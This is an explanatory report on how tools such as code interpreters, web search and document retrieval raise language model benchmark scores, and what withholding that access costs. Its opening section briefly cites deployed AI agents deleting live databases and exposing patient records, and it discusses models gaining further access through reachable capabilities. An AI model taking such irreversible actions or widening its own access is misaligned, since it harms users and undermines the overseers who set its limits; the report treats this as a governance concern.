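# How much tools and environment access raise language model performance, and what restricting them costs

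## What does it mean to give a model tools, and how is the gain measured?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Over the past few years, developers have also connected models to outside software, so that a model can run a calculation, fetch a web page, edit a file or operate a desktop computer. Each of these connections is a tool, meaning a function outside the model that the model can call and that returns its result as text or images. A model has environment access when its tools let it observe and change an outside system, such as a code repository or a browser, over many steps.

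Tools make models more useful, but they also increase the range of things a model can damage. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites deployed systems that deleted live databases and exposed patient records, which they could do only because someone had given them tools for irreversible actions. Withholding some of that access is one precaution, but it also gives up whatever usefulness the access would have added. Anyone considering it therefore needs a way to measure that gain.

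### One tool call, step by step

*OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh et al., 2026) describes a language model as an estimate of P(next token | all preceding tokens), where a token is a word or a piece of one. To write a paragraph, the program picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. Without tools, the model does nothing more than this, so its knowledge stops where its training stopped, it cannot act on the world, and it is often unreliable at operations as simple as adding numbers.

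OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Function calling*, gives the example of a user who asks about the weather in Paris. The user's question reaches the model through the harness, the software that passes the model its inputs, carries out its tool calls and controls what information it keeps between steps. The harness sends the question with a description of one available function, giving its name (get_weather), its purpose and the argument it takes (a location). The model, still only predicting tokens, writes a short structured request containing the function's name and the word "Paris", then stops. The harness reads the request, runs the function and receives a temperature of 25 degrees Celsius. It then calls the model again with the function's description, the original question, the model's request and the result. The model uses this longer input to write that it is 25°C in Paris today.

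The model could also have written another request, which the harness would have run before calling the model a third time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this cycle of gathering context, acting and observing the outcome an "agentic loop" in its glossary. A long programming job repeats the cycle many times, with file contents and error messages in place of the temperature in the Paris example.

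*How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for Claude, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." Hallinan and colleagues formalize this by representing a tool as a name n, documentation d, parameters p and an executable function e. The model's input contains the user's query and the n, d and p of every available tool, but not e. When the model produces a call with particular arguments, the system computes the result r = e(arguments) and appends r to the context, and the model continues from there. A tool can therefore improve an answer only through the text or image it returns, and only if the model uses that output.

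The number of tools in the loop and their exact form both matter for measurement. Tool descriptions take up room in the model's context, the limited text it can work from, and OpenAI bills them as input. It suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn. Form matters because two experiments can both give a model a command line without giving it the same tool. Anthropic publishes fixed definitions for a few common tools, including a command line and a text editor, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with them. The company says Claude calls these more reliably than custom tools that do the same job.

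### Four kinds of access

Most of the evidence on tools concerns one of four kinds of access.

With code execution, the model writes a program, a sandbox (an isolated computer) runs it, and the model receives the printed output. This is the natural remedy for bad arithmetic. With search and retrieval, the model sends a query and receives passages from the open web or a private store of documents, which helps make up for its knowledge ending at training. With structured interfaces to software, the model can use only a fixed set of operations, such as looking up a customer's order or issuing a refund, and it fills in the arguments for each. Control of a whole computer is the least restricted of the four. The model receives pictures of the screen and sends back mouse clicks and keystrokes, so in principle it can operate any program that a person could use on that computer.

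Stein classifies tools in two other ways. The first is by function, which can be perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) or action (changing something outside). The second is by generality, which separates narrow tools that do one thing in a constrained setting from general ones such as a browser or a code interpreter. Stein collected 177,436 public tools written for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting software to models, and estimated their use from downloads. Action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, driven by general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a computer. These percentages are a proxy, because downloads do not show whether a model ever called the tool, but they suggest that people increasingly want their models to have broad access.

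The four kinds overlap. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser if it has the login, or through code execution if it has the right access tokens. Similarly, a model described as "without search" in an experiment can still search if its code interpreter has an internet connection.

### What a model can do and what it may reach

The common claim that tools make a model more capable is imprecise, which causes confusion when discussing restriction. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues distinguish between a system's absolute and contextual capabilities. Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do under any hypothetical set of "available affordances", their term for the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world. Contextual capabilities are what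 it can do right now, with the affordances it actually has. A model that has learned to browse the web but has no internet connection has the absolute capability to browse but not the contextual one. Changing a model's access changes its contextual capabilities but not its absolute ones.

They add a category, reachable capabilities, for what a system could do after using its current affordances to obtain more. GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but with a browser it could find a calculator page and add them there. This category is the hardest to account for when designing restrictions, because one permission can lead to others.

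*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides access into affordances, the technical means to act, and permissions, the authorization to use those means. For example, a system may be able to open a social media site and read posts but lack permission to publish, or it may have permission to publish but no connection to the site. The distinction matters little for measuring performance if the system cannot ignore its permissions, so "permitted access" can cover both. Terminology varies between governance frameworks, and *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) uses "capabilities" for the actions a system can carry out with the tools it has, which is close to what Sharkey and colleagues call contextual capabilities.

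In *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, Bellam (2026) tested the same model with three levels of access to code. The model was Qwen3-14B, a fairly small one that anyone can download. Its task was to read a report of a software problem and name the functions that a programmer would have to change. It succeeded on 12.4% of tasks when it saw only the report, and on 28.2% when it could also search the code for strings of text, read files and list folders. Adding a search by meaning and a map of how the pieces of code connect raised the success rate to 35.4%. Having no access to the code also meant that the model had to answer at once, with no room to explore.

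Each of these three numbers measures what the model can do under particular rules about which tools it may use. No experiment can try every possible set of tools, so no score measures the model's capability in an absolute sense. This includes scores from tests that never mention tools.

### Comparing with and without

Some tasks are access-optional, meaning that a model can attempt them without any tools. Exam questions are the standard example. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) introduced one set of 2,500 questions, Humanity's Last Exam, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. A model can attempt all of them from memory and reasoning. To keep tools from being decisive, the organisers accepted only questions that a simple web search would not answer, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*.

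An access-required task, such as sending an email, is one that nobody can complete without acting on an outside system. Anthropic notes that a model can describe the action but needs a tool to perform it. The score without access is zero by construction, so the gain equals the score with access and doesn't measure what the model can do unaided. Averaging these gains with gains on exam questions would produce a meaningless number.

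A task that seems to require access can sometimes be done without it. Qwen3-14B found the right function in a large body of code in about one case in eight without seeing any of the code. According to Bellam, this no-access score mostly measures how often the problem report already names the function.

The basic way to measure the gain on access-optional tasks is to run a model with and without a given kind of access, then subtract the score without access from the score with it. The difference is due to access only if everything else stays the same, including at least the model, tasks, prompt, token budget and grader. A change in any of these can produce a spurious gain or hide a real one.

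The wording of the prompt can change the measured result, though it seems the least likely factor to do so. Bellam compared a 4-billion-parameter model that had all the tools with a 32-billion-parameter model that had only the basic ones. The smaller model was 7.4 points behind under the main prompt and 0.4 points behind under a paraphrase.

Token budgets are harder to set fairly, because tools use tokens. Search results and error messages fill the context, so a model with tools and a fixed allowance has less room for its own reasoning, while a model with tools and a larger allowance benefits from both the tools and the extra tokens. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, scored 56.8% on the exam without tools and 64.7% with them, according to a third-party summary of Anthropic's test report, *Humanity’s Last Exam*. The set-up with tools combined web search, page fetching and code execution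 with a mechanism that condensed the context every 50,000 tokens, up to 3 million in all. The 7.9-point gain reflects all of these together, so the contribution of search alone can't be separated out.

That mechanism is a feature of the harness, and a harness can change a score substantially without giving the model any new information. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles in which a model acts step by step. In the official harness, which discards the model's reasoning after each action, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI then ran the model in its own set-up, which kept the reasoning and summarised old context instead of cutting it off, and reported 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI defended this by arguing that every benchmark measures the technical set-up along with the model. That seems right, so a score with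 tools from one harness can't be fairly compared with a score without tools from another.

Even an identical grader can be unfair. Bellam's grader wanted locations in a set format, and the code-map tools happened to print locations in that format, ready to copy. During development 46% of the entries from the condition with basic text search were invalid as written, against 13% from the condition with the code map. Had Bellam not added rules to repair them, some of the measured gain would have been a gain in formatting. (Some of it probably still was, for the smallest models.)

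Two more of Bellam's precautions are worth copying. The first was to run each main condition five times and calculate the differences task by task, because results vary between runs. Even at a setting that should have removed the randomness, 27 of 485 tasks came out differently in two runs. The second was a placebo condition, in which tools with the same names and output format returned random pieces of the same code. The real tools beat the placebo for eight of nine models, so the benefit came from what the tools returned rather than from having more tools to call.

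### Stating the gain

Suppose a model completes 40% of a set of tasks without tools and 55% with them. There are three common ways to report this.

The gain in percentage points, 55 − 40 = 15, is the easiest to interpret because it means 15 more tasks in every hundred now succeed.

The share of errors removed is the gain divided by the percentage of tasks the model failed without access. Here the model failed 60% of tasks and gained 15 points, so the share is 15/60, or 25%. This is a net figure, so it would be the same if tools let the model solve 20 more tasks in every hundred but made it fail 5 that it had solved without them.

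The odds ratio is the odds of success with tools divided by the odds without them. The odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67, without tools and 55 to 45, or 1.22, with them, so the ratio is 1.83. Odds ratios are less intuitive than percentage points, but logistic regression, the usual statistical model for pass-or-fail outcomes, yields them directly. They can also be large when scores are near 100%, where percentage-point gains must be small. On an access-required task, the odds without access are zero, so the ratio is undefined.

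For one model on one set of tasks, the three measures always give the same result on whether tools helped, but they can differ on which of two models gained more.

All three measures count tasks, but a completed task may be worth a great deal or nothing. Forgone value is the value a model would produce with full access minus the value it produces under a restriction. This loss falls on whoever would have used the work, and estimating it requires knowing what the tasks are worth as well as how many succeed.

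*The Loss of Control Playbook* forecasts that economic and strategic incentives to grant models wide access may grow as the models become more capable, until restrictions are hard to sustain. Part of this can be tested by measuring whether the value lost by restricting access grows as models get stronger, and on which types of task.

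## How much does running code raise performance?

Of the four kinds of access, code execution has the benefit that is easiest to explain. Without an interpreter (the program that runs code), a model has to write out every step of a calculation, and it can get any step wrong. If each step is right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the answer, a 10-step calculation succeeds about 90% of the time and a 100-step calculation about 37%. With an interpreter, the model only has to write the procedure, which is often no longer for 100 steps than for 10, and the interpreter carries it out exactly.

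The measured gains from running code range from below zero to nearly a hundred percentage points. As one would expect, they are mostly large when the hard part is long, exact computation and small when it is working out what to compute, because an interpreter running the wrong procedure still gives a wrong answer.

### Program-aided prompting

The method's first results date from 2022, when *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues) compared two ways of prompting Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. In the first, known as chain of thought, the prompt contained a few example problems with solutions in prose, and Codex answered new problems in the same style. In the second, the example solutions were short Python programs, with lines such as "money_initial = 23". Codex wrote a similar program for each new problem, an interpreter ran it once, and the result counted as the answer. Codex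 never saw that result, so it couldn't use it to revise the program, as current agents do in a loop.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the model solved 65.6% when it reasoned in prose and 72.0% when it wrote programs. Gao and colleagues then replaced one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell to 23.1% with prose and 61.2% with programs. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the prose was nearly identical for small and large numbers, which suggests that the model still planned the solution correctly and only got the arithmetic wrong.

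Another experiment tested whether the benefit came from the interpreter or merely from laying out the problem as code. When Codex had to write the program and then work out the result itself, it solved 23.2% of the problems, 48.8 points below its score with the interpreter. An ablation like this (an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed) explains where a gain comes from, but the loss from a restriction depends on the best the model can do some other way. Without an interpreter, Codex could still reason in prose, which solved 65.6%, so withholding the interpreter would lower its score by only 6.4 points.

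The loss from removing the interpreter also depends on how many times the model attempts each problem. When Codex made 40 attempts per problem and gave its most common answer, it scored 78.0% with prose reasoning and 80.4% with programs. The repeated attempts closed more than half of the gap between the two methods.

### Withdrawing the interpreter

The numbers in GSM8K are small and the solutions short. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, built a task in which they could lengthen the computation without changing the method. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.)

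The model has to recover a hidden rule one piece at a time. Each example is a row of zeros and ones with an output of 0 or 1. The row begins with switches and ends with 12 data digits. Each piece of the rule pairs one switch with three data digits and fires when all four are 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of pieces fire, and 0 otherwise. The model receives the first g pieces of the rule, where g is the depth, and 32 new examples in which switch g + 1 is on and all later switches are off. It must name the three data digits in piece g + 1. There are 220 ways to choose three digits from 12, so a random guess succeeds about 0.45% of the time.

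A reliable method is to work out, for each example, which known pieces fire and whether they alone account for the output. If they don't, the unknown piece must have fired, so its three digits must all be 1 in that example. With enough examples, the only digits that are 1 in every such case are the three the model has to find. Greater depth adds steps but doesn't make the method conceptually harder. About half the known switches are on in any example, so at depth 127 the method takes roughly 2,000 checks over the 32 examples, and a single mistake gives the wrong verdict on an example.

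Koplow and colleagues first tested four models from the open Qwen3 family, with 4 or 30 billion parameters. Two were "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before answering, and two were "instruct" models, which answer more directly. Each attempted 500 problems at each of six depths from 0 to 31. Without code execution, the smaller instruct model scored about as well as chance even at the easiest settings. The other three did better at shallow depths, but by depth 31 even the best was close to chance. When the models could run code, for up to ten rounds, the smaller thinking model stayed highly accurate at greater depths and the larger one was nearly perfect. The instruct models also improved, but their accuracy still fell with depth.

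Much stronger models failed in the same way, but at greater depths. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 10 of 10 problems at depth 15, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 6 of 10. At depth 127 each solved 3 of 100, and at depth 255 Sol solved 1 of 100 and Opus solved none. With code execution, Sol solved all 50 problems at depth 127 and Opus solved 49. At depth 255 Opus again solved 49 of 50, while Sol solved 44 of the 46 it completed (server errors ended the other four).

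An interpreter also gives a model several turns in which to notice and fix mistakes, and it encourages the model to think in code, which might by itself help it find the right method. To separate these effects from execution, Koplow and colleagues first let the two thinking models solve a problem at depth 31 with the interpreter. They then kept the whole conversation, including the working program and its output, but told the models that they could no longer run anything. Each model received new examples for depth 32 and could revise its prediction up to three times. The smaller model was right 0.2% of the time at first and 0% after its revisions. The larger one stayed at 0.4%, about what guessing would achieve.

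Neither self-reflection nor thinking in code explains the gain at this depth. Each model had a correct program and time to reconsider, but still couldn't carry out the computation. The experiment can't show whether seeing a program would help with computations short enough to finish without running code, because unaided models are already guessing at depth 31.

Revision helped when the model had something to check its work against. At depth 127, the larger thinking model often needed only one tool call, while the smaller one needed several rounds of running and repairing its code. Extra tokens don't seem to explain the gain, because average token use at depth 31 rose by at most about 35%, and the larger models often used fewer tokens with tools than without them.

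This is close to a best case for code, since a short program solves the task completely. The gain can be this large when computation is the only difficulty, but few ordinary tasks are like that.

### What fits into a token budget

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) formalizes the argument. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding answers that a program can verify as correct. Lin and Xu adopt the claim from earlier theoretical work that this training only shifts probability among solutions a text-only model could already produce, so a solution with zero probability before training still has zero probability afterwards. They prove two theorems about how tools overcome this limit.

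The first result concerns probability. A solution counts as within reach if the model writes it with probability at least ε, a small fixed threshold. Suppose a problem's solution needs the output of a function that returns a random m-bit string for each input. A model with access to the function calls it and copies the result. A model without access has to guess, and is right with probability 1/2^m. Its chance of writing the whole solution is therefore the other model's chance multiplied by 1/2^m, which falls below ε once m is large enough. This is fairly unsurprising, because reasoning can't recover a random string.

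The second theorem, which bears more directly on code, is that tools strictly enlarge the set of strategies feasible under a given token budget. A strategy here is an algorithm, however the model expresses it. It is feasible under a budget of B tokens if the model has some chance of carrying it out in at most B tokens, counting the prompt and everything the tools return. Every strategy that is feasible without tools remains feasible with them, because the model can choose not to use them. Tools also make new strategies feasible. Checking every number from 1 to N takes a few dozen tokens as a Python loop, whatever N is. In prose it takes some tokens for each number, so the total grows in proportion to N. For any budget B, there is therefore a problem size at which the program still fits and the prose version no longer does.

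The proof relies on generous assumptions. It assumes that a model with tools can behave exactly like one without, but a real model with tools tends to use them, and their descriptions take up part of the token budget. The budget also ignores computing time, so a ten-line program that would run for a century counts as feasible. Perhaps most importantly, the theorem counts strategies rather than solved problems. A text-only model can add the numbers from 1 to a million without a loop, because N(N + 1)/2 gives the answer in one line, and it fails only when it has no such shortcut.

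The theorems prove that tools can extend what a model can do, but not how often this matters. To measure this, Lin and Xu used pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. At k = 1 this measures reliability, but at large k it comes closer to measuring what the model can do at all. They trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 maths problems to use a Python interpreter, then tested it on 512 of the hardest problems in an olympiad-level collection. With one attempt per problem, the text-only model solved 35.9% and the model with Python solved 51.3%. With 256 attempts, they solved 68.4% and 82.0%, so the gap narrowed only from 15.4 percentage points to 13.7.

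Given 256 attempts at each problem, the model with Python solved some problems that the text-only model never solved (15.4% of the whole set) and missed others that the text-only model did solve (1.8%). Some of those misses may be bad luck, but the data don't quite fit the theorem, which implies that the model with Python can solve everything the text-only model can.

Part of the gap could also come from training rather than from access to Python. Lin and Xu label the model with Python as trained by reinforcement learning, but label the text-only model in this test simply as Qwen3 8B. I worry more about this at one attempt than at 256, since the earlier work they cite found that training on text alone tends to raise performance at one attempt but not at 256.

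They also found that the interpreter helped with more than calculation. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate how well each problem suited standard computation. Python helped most on the most computational problems, but it still added about 9 points at 256 attempts on the least computational ones. In the solutions they read, the tested model often used code to test a conjecture on particular cases before trying to prove anything. In others, it used mathematical insight to turn a problem into one that code could search. For one geometry problem, it derived an equation by hand and then had Python check all 10,000 candidate pairs of numbers.

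A modified training method made the model call Python earlier and raised its average from 1.3 to 3.3 rounds of code per problem, but its accuracy stayed the same.

### How a ceiling hides the gain

Lin and Xu also used the AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems a year. On the 2025 problems, their text-only model scored 51.8% with one attempt and their model with Python scored 68.4%, a gain of 16.6 points. With 256 attempts, the scores were 86.7% and 96.7%, or 26 and 29 of the 30 problems, so the gain could have been at most one problem larger.

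OpenAI's 2025 models come even closer to the limit. With tools, OpenAI reports 98.4% on AIME 2025 for o3 and 99.5% for o4-mini. Its smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 98.7%, slightly above the 97.9% of the larger gpt-oss-120b. The 0.8-point difference is about a quarter of one problem, so the exam no longer separates these models. OpenAI's chart gives AIME scores only with tools, so the gain from tools could be almost any size. A model that scored 99.5% with tools would have gained 39.5 points if it scored 60% without them, but only half a point if it scored 99%.

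The choice of measure strongly affects how large the gain from Python appears. Suppose a model scores 90% without Python and 99.5% with it. Its gain of 9.5 points is smaller than the 16.6 points gained by Lin and Xu's much weaker model. But Python removes 95% of its errors, compared with 34% for the weaker model, and the odds ratio is about 22, compared with 2.

Older tests have lost their room for improvement in the same way. *TIDE-Bench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, solves 81% of GSM8K without tools. In 2022, Codex solved 72.0% with an interpreter.

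*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests twelve models, with and without Python, on 266 easier and 329 harder problems of the same kind, a comparison that can help show the effect of a ceiling. The problems are generated combinatorial tasks, such as finding a graph with certain properties or a schedule that breaks no rules. The model must either produce a valid solution or correctly report that none exists, and a program checks the answer. The Python environment included constraint solvers, which are programs that search for values that satisfy a list of conditions, and each model had at most eight rounds of tool calls.

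| Model | Harder set, no tools (%) | Harder set, with Python (%) | Gain (points) | Gain on easier set (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9 | 80.9 | +14.0 | +4.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1 | 66.6 | +8.5 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7 | 72.9 | +21.2 | +7.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 47.4 | 66.3 | +18.9 | +7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6 | 77.5 | +34.9 | +4.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5 | 41.3 | +1.8 | −10.9 |
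| gpt-oss-120b | 39.5 | 36.5 | −3.0 | +2.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.9 | 59.9 | +24.0 | +5.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34.0 | 36.5 | +2.5 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.9 | 62.3 | +37.4 | +16.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5 | 70.5 | +52.0 | +14.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.5 | 31.9 | +23.4 | +4.9 |

Pati and colleagues report that Python raised scores on the harder set by an average of 28 points. That figure matches the average for six of the models (GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20, the two Claude models and the two Gemini models), while the average over all twelve is about 20. On the easier set, the same six models gained only 8.3 points on average, less than a third as much. But Python removed a similar share of their errors on both sets, 45% on the easier one and 50% on the harder one.

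The table also shows how much the gain varies between models on identical problems. With Python, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 52 points and rose from eleventh place to fourth. It ran without extended thinking, so it couldn't reason at length before answering. Unaided, it judged correctly whether a solution existed for 72.0% of the problems, but gave a fully correct answer to only 18.5%. Python did the searching that other models had partly done in their reasoning. This resembles the 2022 result, in which 40 attempts in prose provided much of the benefit of an interpreter. The 52-point gain therefore probably overstates what the model would lose without Python in normal use.

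Accuracy also depends on how many rounds of tool calls a model is allowed. When Pati and colleagues rescored the recorded runs as if they had stopped after four rounds instead of eight, accuracy fell by up to 37 points. This is likely an upper estimate of the effect of a tighter limit, because a model told it had only four rounds might have used them differently.

Solvers are unusually well suited to combinatorial search, and a program can check every answer. Research mathematics mostly requires proofs, so these gains may not carry over to it.

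### When the interpreter is the only tool

An interpreter provides exact computation but no knowledge of physics or medicine. *ToolLibGen* (2025) compares three ways for a model to answer questions in science, mathematics and medicine: reasoning in prose, writing programs with an interpreter as its only tool, and calling ready-made functions from a library. GPT-5 had built the library from worked solutions to more than 200,000 questions, writing functions for individual questions and then merging those that overlapped. When a model described what it needed, a search returned the five closest functions.

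The test made 18 comparisons, across three models and six sets of questions. The interpreter alone did worse than prose reasoning in 16 of them, and both exceptions were in mathematics. The library did better than prose in all 18. On questions not used to build the library, GPT-4.1 averaged 57.1% in prose, 52.2% with the interpreter and 60.6% with the library.

Two of the six sets contained only questions that prose reasoning had already failed once, which should have favoured any other method. This makes the interpreter's poor results on both sets more convincing, but it also weakens the evidence from the library's gains there, especially as GPT-5 had built the library from the same pool of questions. On the new questions, which are a fairer test, the library added 3.5 to 6.5 points, depending on the model.

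The researchers conclude that what a tool encodes matters more than whether the model can run code. That seems right for these questions, but the library also passed on knowledge from GPT-5 to models that were mostly weaker. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would gain as much from a library it could have written itself.

Two differences help reconcile this result with Lin and Xu's. Their model had practised with the interpreter during training, while the models here only received instructions to use it, and many medical questions require little computation. Models can also answer wrongly when they have a useful function. In a sample of 50 mistakes that GPT-4.1 made with the mathematics library, the most common fault was that the model stuck to its own reasoning and ignored what the function offered. Li and colleagues also found that the benefit of tools depends strongly on the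 task, and is more consistent on tasks that rely heavily on retrieving information.

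## How much do web search and document retrieval raise performance?

Search gives a model facts that it never learned and can't calculate, so it helps on different tasks from a code interpreter. The gains are large when the model can find a page that states the answer, but small when most of the work remains after it finds the page. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) reports that search raised scores by up to 74.5 points on questions about recent news, but raised GPT-5's score only from 24.8% to 30.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions are hard to answer with a simple web search.

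### From a single lookup to a search agent

Search set-ups differ widely in how much control they give the model. In the simplest, software compares the user's question with a fixed store of documents and pastes the closest matches into the prompt. The model then answers from them. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced this method in 2020 as retrieval-augmented generation. A year later OpenAI presented WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could write its own queries in a text-only browser, follow links and collect quotations before answering.

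Current models can run a single web search, work as search agents, or do something in between. In a single search, the model writes one query and receives a list of titles, addresses and short extracts. A search agent searches many times, opening pages and writing new queries based on what it has read.

How much searching a question needs depends on what information the model lacks. If the question is about an event after the model's training ended, one query is often enough, because the question usually names the event. One query is also often enough for facts that appear too rarely in the training text for the model to learn them, such as the home town of a jazz band in a Karen Russell short story. A fixed document store can supply either kind of fact, but only if it contains the right document.

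Questions that require a chain of facts are harder. In one example, the agent has to identify a structure in eastern Australia that is over 50 metres long, was rebuilt in 2016, hosts a yearly dinner and no longer serves its original purpose. The answer is Shorncliffe Pier in Brisbane. The question contains no name to search for, so the agent has to find candidates and check each one against the conditions.

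Search can also confirm an answer that the model already suspects. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that in a test by Fan and colleagues, agents solved many questions from BrowseComp, a well-known set of multi-step search questions, in only a few steps. On LiveBrowseComp, a more recent counterpart, the agents no longer solved questions quickly and needed far more rounds of search.

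### One model with and without search

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI systems, launched a Search Index to compare the firms that sell web search to AI developers. It tests each firm's search with the same harness and the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna at medium reasoning effort. The harness gives the model one tool that sends a query to the search provider and returns up to ten results, and another that fetches the text of a page. The model scores zero on a task if it doesn't submit an answer within 25 turns.

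The index averages scores on three benchmarks. DeepSearchQA has 900 broad research questions, many with lists as answers, and is scored by F1, which penalises wrong and missing items. For BrowseComp, the index uses 200 of the harder questions. AA-Omniscience has 600 unpublished factual questions across six subject areas.

| Benchmark | No search | All 11 search products | Top-scoring product | Gain with top product (points) |
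|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSearchQA (F1) | 45 | 62–81 | 81 | +36 |
| BrowseComp (accuracy, %) | 17 | 59–77 | 77 | +60 |
| AA-Omniscience (accuracy, %) | 38 | 56–73 | 67 | +29 |
| Search Index | 33 | 65–75 | 75 | +42 |

BrowseComp gains the most, probably because a model rarely has a whole chain of obscure facts memorized. AA-Omniscience gains the least, and even with the best product, the model gets 27% of the questions wrong. Some of the gain on AA-Omniscience may come from the model answering more often rather than from better information. The benchmark lets a model decline to answer, which this index counts as a failure, and Artificial Analysis notes that a model given search results tends to answer every time.

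The model can work for up to 25 turns with search but answers in a single call without it. Artificial Analysis didn't test a model with 25 turns and no search, so the 42-point gain combines the effect of search with that of extra steps.

Search probably accounts for most of the gain, at least on BrowseComp. The model wrote about 4,100 tokens per task there without search and only 1,600 to 2,900 with it, so the gain didn't come from longer reasoning. On AA-Omniscience, the model wrote two to three times as much with search, so longer reasoning could explain more of the gain, although it does little to help a model recall a fact it never learned.

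### What search costs

Adding the top-scoring search product, the "advanced" tier from a company called Parallel, raises the model's cost per task from $0.0029 to $0.084, or 29 times as much. If each index point means one more task solved per hundred, the extra cost is about 19 cents per additional task solved. Average time per task rises from 13.8 to 35.9 seconds.

Search fees make up 4.8 of the 8.4 cents. The rest pays for the model to read the results, so better results can lower the total. Parallel's "basic" tier charges slightly less for searching, but the model then uses about 339,000 tokens per task, compared with 169,000 on the advanced tier, which brings the total to 11 cents. Across the 11 products, the more expensive ones don't reliably score higher. The cheapest costs 6 cents per task and scores 67, while the most expensive costs 19 cents and scores 66.

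Search can also add little delay. With the fastest product, a task takes only 1.3 seconds longer than without search, because the queries return quickly and the model writes less reasoning on the harder tasks.

On the live leaderboard of Artificial Analysis (2026), with data to 27 November 2026, the same model still scores 33 without search but now scores 86 with the best product, at 3.7 cents and 16.2 seconds per task. The cost has fallen, probably partly because the leaderboard now applies a discount to text that the model rereads on each turn. Firecrawl, one of the original products, has the same scores and search fee as before, but its model cost has dropped from 4.5 cents to 1.2 cents.

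The gain from search rose from 42 points to 53 in about three months without any change in the model. Better search products can therefore increase the performance lost by withholding search, so a trend in that loss isn't by itself evidence about stronger models.

### How much the first search contributes

LiveNewsBench shows how much of the gain requires an agent. Zhang and colleagues generate its questions from recent news, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. A typical question combines facts from several articles. Their main test used 200 human-checked questions about events in November and December 2025.

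Nine models scored between 3.5% and 21.5% without search, and between 27.0% and 84.5% with up to five searches and five page visits. The scores without search include some sensible guesses. For example, when asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock, several models said the CIA, apparently because of its history of covert operations.

Zhang and colleagues then varied the number of searches while still allowing five page visits. GPT-5.2 scored 21.5% with no search, 62.5% with one, 72.5% with three and 74.5% with seven, so the first search provided 41 of the 53 points it gained. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained more from further searches, scoring 13.0% with none, 53.5% with one and 79.0% with three.

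The results are hard to interpret above three searches. Claude fell from 82.0% with five searches to 67.0% with seven, and GPT-4.1 fell from 72.5% to 66.5%, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent. The gain from one search to three is also inflated for some open models, which often failed when limited to one search because they broke the required output format.

### Holding the documents fixed

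The open web changes daily, and search companies don't publish how they rank pages. *BrowseComp-Plus*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, avoids both problems by using a fixed collection of 100,195 documents for 830 BrowseComp questions. Annotators checked that the collection contained the evidence for every question, and the researchers added many misleading documents on related subjects.

A model searches this collection through a retriever, a program that finds the documents that best match a query. Each search returns the first 512 tokens of each of the five best matches. One of the retrievers, BM25, dates from the 1990s and looks for words that the query and a document share, giving more weight to rare ones. Another, Qwen3-Embed-8B, is a neural network that converts each text to a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.

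| Model | No retriever (%) | BM25 (%) | Qwen3-Embed-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b (high effort) | 3.1 | 28.7 | 42.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | 14.3 | 36.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 19.0 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 | 3.5 | 10.4 |

The comparison between the last two columns avoids the confound in the Search Index, because the model works in the same loop both times and only the returned documents differ. With the better retriever, GPT-5 gained 14.2 points and GPT-4.1 gained 20.8. Extra turns can't explain these gains, because both models made fewer searches (GPT-5 made 21.7 per question instead of 23.2).

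Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the relevant documents directly, and its score rose to 93.5%. It could understand the evidence for nearly every question, so its main weakness was finding that evidence. When it had to search for itself, letting it open whole documents instead of reading only the beginnings raised its score from 35.4% to 43.6%. DeepLearning.AI's *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* reports a similar pattern in a test of six models on the live web, run by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford and Together AI. When those models got questions about daily news wrong, it was usually because they had retrieved unhelpful articles.

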